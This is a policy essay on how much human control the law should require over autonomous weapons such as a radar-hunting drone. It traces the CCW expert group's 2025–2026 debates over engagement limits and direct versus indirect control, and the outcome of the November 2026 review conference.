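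An aircraft that hunts radars usually has time to circle while an officer looks at its pictures, because a fixed radar will usually still be there in ten minutes. A radar mounted on a lorry may leave less time, because its crew may pack up and go. If the officer has too little time, her workload is the more likely reason.

Suppose an officer needs five minutes to examine a site properly. If she oversees one aircraft that makes four strikes in six hours, she needs 20 minutes. If she oversees ten aircraft that each make 12 strikes in the same period, she needs ten hours for the 120 decisions. She has only three minutes for each on average, and less when requests arrive close together. This shortage of time results from staffing decisions, and an air force can correct it by assigning more officers or flying fewer aircraft at a time.

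### When the link is lost

Jamming is a more serious obstacle, because adding staff won't get an answer through when the link is down. But it matters what the aircraft was doing when it lost contact.

Suppose the officer examines the second radar at 07:08 and approves the strike. The enemy jams the link at 07:09, and the aircraft fires at 07:10. It has finished an attack on a radar that she chose, much as a guided missile does after launch. If the aircraft is still out of contact at 08:00 and fires on a third radar it has just found, it begins an attack that she never considered and that only a standing order could have authorised. A rule that requires fresh authorisation can allow the strike on the second radar and forbid the strike on the third.

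The rule would also have to limit each approval to one particular object. If the aircraft loses track of the second radar and picks up a similar signal 3 km away, the old approval should not cover the new signal. The approval would also have to expire. The American paper accepts that even a strike on an authorised target can be "unintended" if the facts have changed significantly since someone authorised it, for instance because of a ceasefire. Once the approval has expired, an aircraft with no link can only break off, which is one of the two options that Directive 3000.09 allows.

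As with renewal, the enemy can exploit a requirement to ask again by jamming the link. The commander can have the aircraft fly back into radio range to ask, but if the radar is 15 km inside the jammed area, the trip out and back takes 12 minutes at 150 km/h. That delay may be acceptable for a fixed radar but not for one about to move. If she must not miss radars that are about to move, she will need a standing order for them, and she has to justify that order by what she knew before the link failed.

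### One careful decision or several hurried ones

Devitt argues that people should do most of their thinking before the mission, when they have time. Human Rights Watch (2025) told governments that control should come at the time of the attack, "not long before", because the situation may change quickly. Both concerns are justified, since a hurried officer misses things that a careful planner would have noticed, but a planner cannot see what changes after the planning is done.

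A calculation with invented figures shows when each matters more. Suppose that at take-off, ten out of every 100 sites already have a good reason not to be struck, such as a house behind the radar. Careful planners with photographs find nine of the ten. An officer who takes a hurried look just before each strike finds four out of every ten problems, old or new. This is worse than the cadets' rate because a family indoors is harder to spot than the shape of a wing. The table shows how many problems remain undetected.

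| New problems after take-off, per 100 sites | Careful planning only | Hurried approvals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 31 | 24 | 18.6 |

One careful decision is much better than a series of hurried ones when little changes, but even poor approvals do better than good planning when a lot changes. Combining careful planning with fresh approval gives the best result in every row. This assumes that the planners work just as hard when they know somebody will look again later, and that the officer does not make things worse by rejecting good targets, as the weaker students in Tel Aviv in effect did.

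The figures in the planning column also assume that the commander has the photographs. A commander who has never seen the sites cannot find any of the problems in advance, so she would miss 10, 20 and 40 of them in the three rows, and a hurried look at the second radar would be the only check anyone made.

### Making the approval worth having

Supporters of fresh authorisation can reply that if people approve attacks carelessly, the approval process should be improved rather than dropped. The evidence mostly supports them. People deferred to the machine less when they had learned the task well, and their judgement added most when they had good evidence of their own. After the Patriot shootdowns, investigators asked for more human control and for the means to exercise it.

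An air force could show the officer the site and have her record her own view before she sees the machine's classification, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. It could give her information that the aircraft lacks, such as flight plans, the positions of friendly troops or a photograph from the day before. It could also limit how many requests she handles in an hour. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs prompt people to check a machine's output, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

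Some approvals can't be improved enough to add real judgement, because the missile arrives in 20 seconds or the officer has no way of seeing what the aircraft's sensors missed. Requiring approval in those cases may do harm. Douer and Meyer warn that people may be included in a system merely to satisfy a regulation, then be held legally responsible for outcomes they hardly influenced. Governments would do better to admit that such a weapon operates under a standing order and limit the order accordingly.

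None of these studies measured how well officers approve one real strike after another, and armed forces are in the best position to find out. During exercises, they could mix weather radars and occupied sites in with the genuine targets and count how many the officers reject early and late in a shift. If officers with enough time and their own information still approved nearly all of them, the case for asking again before each attack would be much weaker.

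## What rule states have been willing to write down

The latest drafts from the CCW expert group did not require a new human order before each attack. Their closest provision limited how many engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. This limit was in the working text for at least eight months, until the chair removed it in the last week of the talks.

In 2025 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had asked delegates whether people must always exercise judgement and control while a weapon is selecting and engaging a target, or whether they may sometimes do so less directly, for instance beforehand. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from disarmament campaigners, printed his questions. The dispute over the number of engagements was partly about how to answer them.

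### The limit in the December draft

Under the GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025, states should ensure that the people responsible for using an autonomous weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects. One way to do this was to restrict an operation's scale, which covers what kinds of target the weapon may attack, for how long, over how wide an area, and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".

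This provision was weak because it was a recommendation, set no figure, and did not specify what should happen when a weapon reached its limit.

Still, no other item on the list dealt specifically with a weapon that goes on from one target to the next. It also had a practical advantage over the per-attack condition, because it counted engagements rather than attacks. Governments that disagree about whether a six-hour flight is one attack or several can still agree on how many missiles the aircraft has fired. (They would have to agree that each missile is one engagement, which the draft did not define.)

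Under other safeguards on the same list, a person was to assess the legal obligations, the weapon was not to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, and either it had to be possible to deactivate the weapon in time or the weapon had to be able to disable itself. All of this was provisional, since the group worked on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was.

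The draft that the chair circulated in July 2026 still included a limit on the number of engagements. In August the ICRC urged governments to keep the detail in the draft's list of limits. It also repeated its calls to ban targeting people and to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature. On 1 September Human Rights Watch's statement to the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), recommended keeping the limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements.

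### How the number came out

By then the chair had offered delegates a revised version of these paragraphs, without the number. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records their debate that afternoon. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so it is a reasonable guide to what delegates argued but not to their exact words.

Denmark welcomed the deletion of the number without explaining why. Nigeria wanted it restored, calling it a concrete operational safeguard and saying that its loss would weaken a carefully balanced package. The ICRC also wanted it restored, and said that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt had asked for the same that morning.

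The case for deleting the number of engagements seems to have been that it was redundant, because the text still referred to the scale of the operation. Norway conceded that "scale" covers the number of engagements, but wanted the guidance to be as concrete as possible. Norway had the stronger argument, because the chair's version still spelled out the types of targets, duration and geographical scope, which "scale" also covers. Redundancy therefore doesn't explain why only the number was deleted, and some governments probably objected to the number itself.

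China wanted to cut more and keep only the types of targets. It found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too restrictive, because armed forces can comply with the law in different ways in different battles. Under China's version, a standing order for the radar aircraft would have had to specify radars, but the text would not have mentioned limits on area or duration, such as the 20 km square and the six hours.

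Norway also explained that the results are more likely to stay in line with what the commander judged and intended before she activated the weapon if someone has to reauthorise it after a set number of engagements. This limit would not require anyone to approve each target, and Norway did not suggest a figure for it.

### Is a decision before activation enough?

The larger argument that afternoon was about a sentence on control. The chair's version allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined that using the weapon would comply with the law, based on the anticipated effects of the attack. A commander could apparently meet this requirement by making that determination before take-off.

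Norway objected to the sentence for this reason. It accepted that a determination before activation can be enough, but said that it is not always enough, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Ecuador also said that a prior human evaluation is not enough by itself.

Pakistan's more precise criticism was that the word "provided" let the determination replace control, when it should have been the reason for exercising control. A state could meet the whole requirement by deciding in good faith that its weapon would comply, even if it had no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act.

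If the two governments agree a ceasefire while the enemy is jamming the link, the commander cannot stop the aircraft's next strike, however carefully she planned. She has complied with a rule that requires only care, but a rule that requires the capacity to stop a strike would have obliged her to arrange some way of stopping the aircraft or to write an order that expired sooner.

Israel objected to the same sentence for the opposite reason. It feared that governments might read the sentence as requiring a human determination in each specific use, which Israel said the law does not require and which seemed to contradict the idea of indirect control. It argued that people can also exercise judgement and control through measures they take before using the weapon. Israel proposed that the text require only that the weapon's use comply with IHL, without specifying how.

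This would change less than it appears to, because IHL itself judges an attack partly by what the attacker expected and checked. A person must have weighed the expected harm at the second radar, unless a machine may do this, as Jensen believes. Israel's wording would therefore help a government that wants to rely on software for these judgements more than one that wants its commanders to make them early.

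### Control throughout the operation

Ireland had offered an alternative, which Pakistan and several others supported. Under it, people would have to judge what the law required and remain able to act on that judgement throughout the weapon's operation, however they exercised control. Ireland specified in the text that this did not mean constant direct control.

Singapore still understood the proposal to require constant control. It pointed out that air defence threats arrive within seconds, and that nobody could think quickly enough to intervene meaningfully while the system was running. It called the proposal impossible to put into practice and in tension with the idea of autonomy. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack, though an autonomous weapon's own software might still be able to.

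Norway answered that the proposal required less than Singapore supposed. Whenever the law requires a person to make a judgement, she must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. On this reading, a ship's crew need not be able to stop the gun between two missiles five seconds apart, as long as the law doesn't require a new judgement in those five seconds, but they would have to be able to switch it off when an airliner is due to pass.

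Singapore's example is a good reason not to demand human intervention at every moment, but it proves little about weapons that have time to wait, such as the radar aircraft. Finland's point and Jensen's point about shells that nobody can call back apply to a missile in flight, but not to an aircraft still on its way to the second radar.

The United States proposed a partial move towards Ireland's position. It acknowledged the worry that a long time might pass between a human judgement and the weapon's effects, and suggested listing measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene, as necessary under the law and "to the extent feasible". Like the existing duty to take feasible precautions, this might oblige a commander to use a working link, but would require nothing of her while the enemy was jamming it.

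The United States also said that IHL does not set abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. It preferred a rule, modelled on the CCW's mines protocol, that forces should, where feasible, neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves the military purpose they activated it for. That rule would help after a ceasefire if anyone could reach the aircraft, but not while the commander still wanted radars destroyed and no longer knew what was beside them.

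### Control over effects

Israel and Singapore were arguing against constant control, but hardly anyone in the debate was asking for it. The ICRC, which has pressed for binding limits since 2021, said that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. What it requires is that people control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The ICRC derived this from existing rules that require users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. It said that Switzerland, Ireland and France had made the same point. (Sri Lanka was an exception. It wanted continuous oversight, and warned that accepting "indirect" control would reduce control to programming before the mission.)

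A commander can control a weapon's effects without steering it. If she sends the aircraft over an empty desert for 20 minutes with two missiles, she has limited what it can do, even if she has no further contact with it. The ICRC therefore did not need to ask for a fresh order before the second strike. But controlling a mission's effects on average does not satisfy the words "a specific attack". If the second strike is a separate attack, the commander must be able to anticipate and limit its effects.

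The ICRC also tried to reassure governments that the list of measures was modest. It set no maximum area or duration, and part of it required only that users *can* limit a weapon's effects, which left them to decide how far to do so. The ICRC considered this the minimum, so it held that the measures could not be optional. Canada and Australia said they did not regard the measures as obligations in every case, and Israel wanted to introduce them with "where appropriate".

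The United States thought "can" was too weak. It argued that people must actually limit the weapon's effects as the law requires, and that a commander does not comply merely because someone is able to limit them. This wording is stronger, but it adds nothing to the commander's existing duties.

Delegations also spent much of the afternoon debating the order of two words. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control", which Belgium recalled was already a concession by governments that had wanted "meaningful human control". The chair now proposed "control and human judgement". Israel supported the change because the old phrase could lead people to think of ongoing human control over the weapon. Pakistan opposed the change because "control" without "human" in front of it might include a machine controlling itself. Britain's position suggests that Pakistan's concern was reasonable.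 Britain said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that compliance may require, but it insisted that the judgement must be human.

### What the experts adopted

On Thursday 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he introduced it by saying that the measures were in essence in line with the group's 2023 report, with clarifications to make them workable. He did not mention restoring the number of engagements. Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward and urged others not to dilute it further.

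The group adopted its final report at the end of the session, officially on Friday 4 September, though the chair had said they would "stop the clock" and the talks ran into the early hours of Saturday. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed on a text that was not yet public. The United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2026), now lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

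This account of the report relies on descriptions by the chair and by Human Rights Watch, not on its text. The chair presented the report the following week to a committee preparing the review conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, specifies how people exercise them, and lists relevant measures. Human Rights Watch agreed that the requirement of human control and judgement had survived, along with restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. But it called the report significantly watered down and blamed Russia and the United States, among others.

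| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Chair's version of 1 September 2026 | Adopted report, as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of engagements | States should limit it | Deleted | Neither description mentions it |
| Duration and area | States should limit them | Still listed | Neither description mentions them |
| Control and judgement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control, direct or indirect, and human judgement | Control and human judgement, as a requirement for complying with the law |
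| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Still listed | Removed |

The number probably stayed out, because the chair had deleted it and there is no sign that he restored it. The limits on duration and area probably stayed in, since they were in his version and Human Rights Watch does not list them among the losses. But that list is not a complete guide, because it also omits the number, which Human Rights Watch had asked governments to keep.

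Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, or to their being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. This matters for standing orders, which depend on the commander knowing how the weapon will behave. The chair said that the text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly overlaps with the deleted wording.

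### Which orders the text covers

Shortly before the group adopted the report, the chair recorded how the group understood the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to that Friday's United Nations transcript, he distinguished between a group of targets that personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified, and a class of targets from which the weapon selects what to strike. A weapon that selects targets within a class still counts as autonomous.

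An aircraft under orders to strike any radar of a stated type inside a square is therefore an autonomous weapon, and the elements apply to it. It is less clear whether the definition covers the aircraft if the commander has picked both radars from photographs. The chair's distinction suggests that it may not cover a weapon that only strikes targets people have chosen. But he also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, and the aircraft can search for radars by itself whether or not the commander uses that ability.

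At the same meeting, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase. It added that the clause on mission parameters, which was evidently still in the text, does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised earlier. Its examples were self-protection and navigation, so the statement is not a general licence for attacks under a standing order. Nobody else spoke before the chair suspended the meeting, but that does not show that other states agreed.

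### What the agreed text permits

As far as the descriptions show, a commander could follow any of the four views without departing from the agreed text. She may judge each attack separately, as Article 36 wants, and may even insist on a fresh order before each one, but nothing in the descriptions suggests that she must do either.

The text is closest to the view that one human decision can cover many attacks. Under it, a commander has exercised human judgement if she has good grounds before take-off for expecting every strike to be lawful. Those who regard a standing order as a form of control can cite the chair's version, which accepted indirect control, though Pakistan would ask what the commander could still do once the aircraft had left. Supporters of set limits have won a list of things to limit, but it gives no figures and probably omits the number of engagements.

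The chair's version referred to the anticipated effects of "the attack". If that wording stayed in the text, governments that share Article 36's view could still argue that people must make a separate determination for every attack, which is the reading Israel wanted to exclude. But a government could avoid that requirement by counting the whole flight as one attack.

The text does not permit a standing order that nobody has thought through, but existing law already forbids that.

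### The review conference of November 2026

France and Portugal reminded the others during the final session that the experts' report is not a treaty. The CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva for five days in November, was to decide whether the report would become the basis of one. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

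The parties decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Russia had told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control. Austria had argued that another round of discussion would not resolve what the experts had left open, and wanted a mandate to negotiate. At the conference, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The same report says that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

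The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that it gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol among the options. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating one at once, and pointed out that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

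Norway and Nigeria can propose the limit on engagements again during those two years. To get it into an agreed text, they would have to persuade Denmark, which welcomed its removal, and China, which wanted to remove the limits on duration and area as well. If the instrument is not binding, some governments may find a numerical limit easier to accept, but a commander could then ignore it without breaking any new rule.
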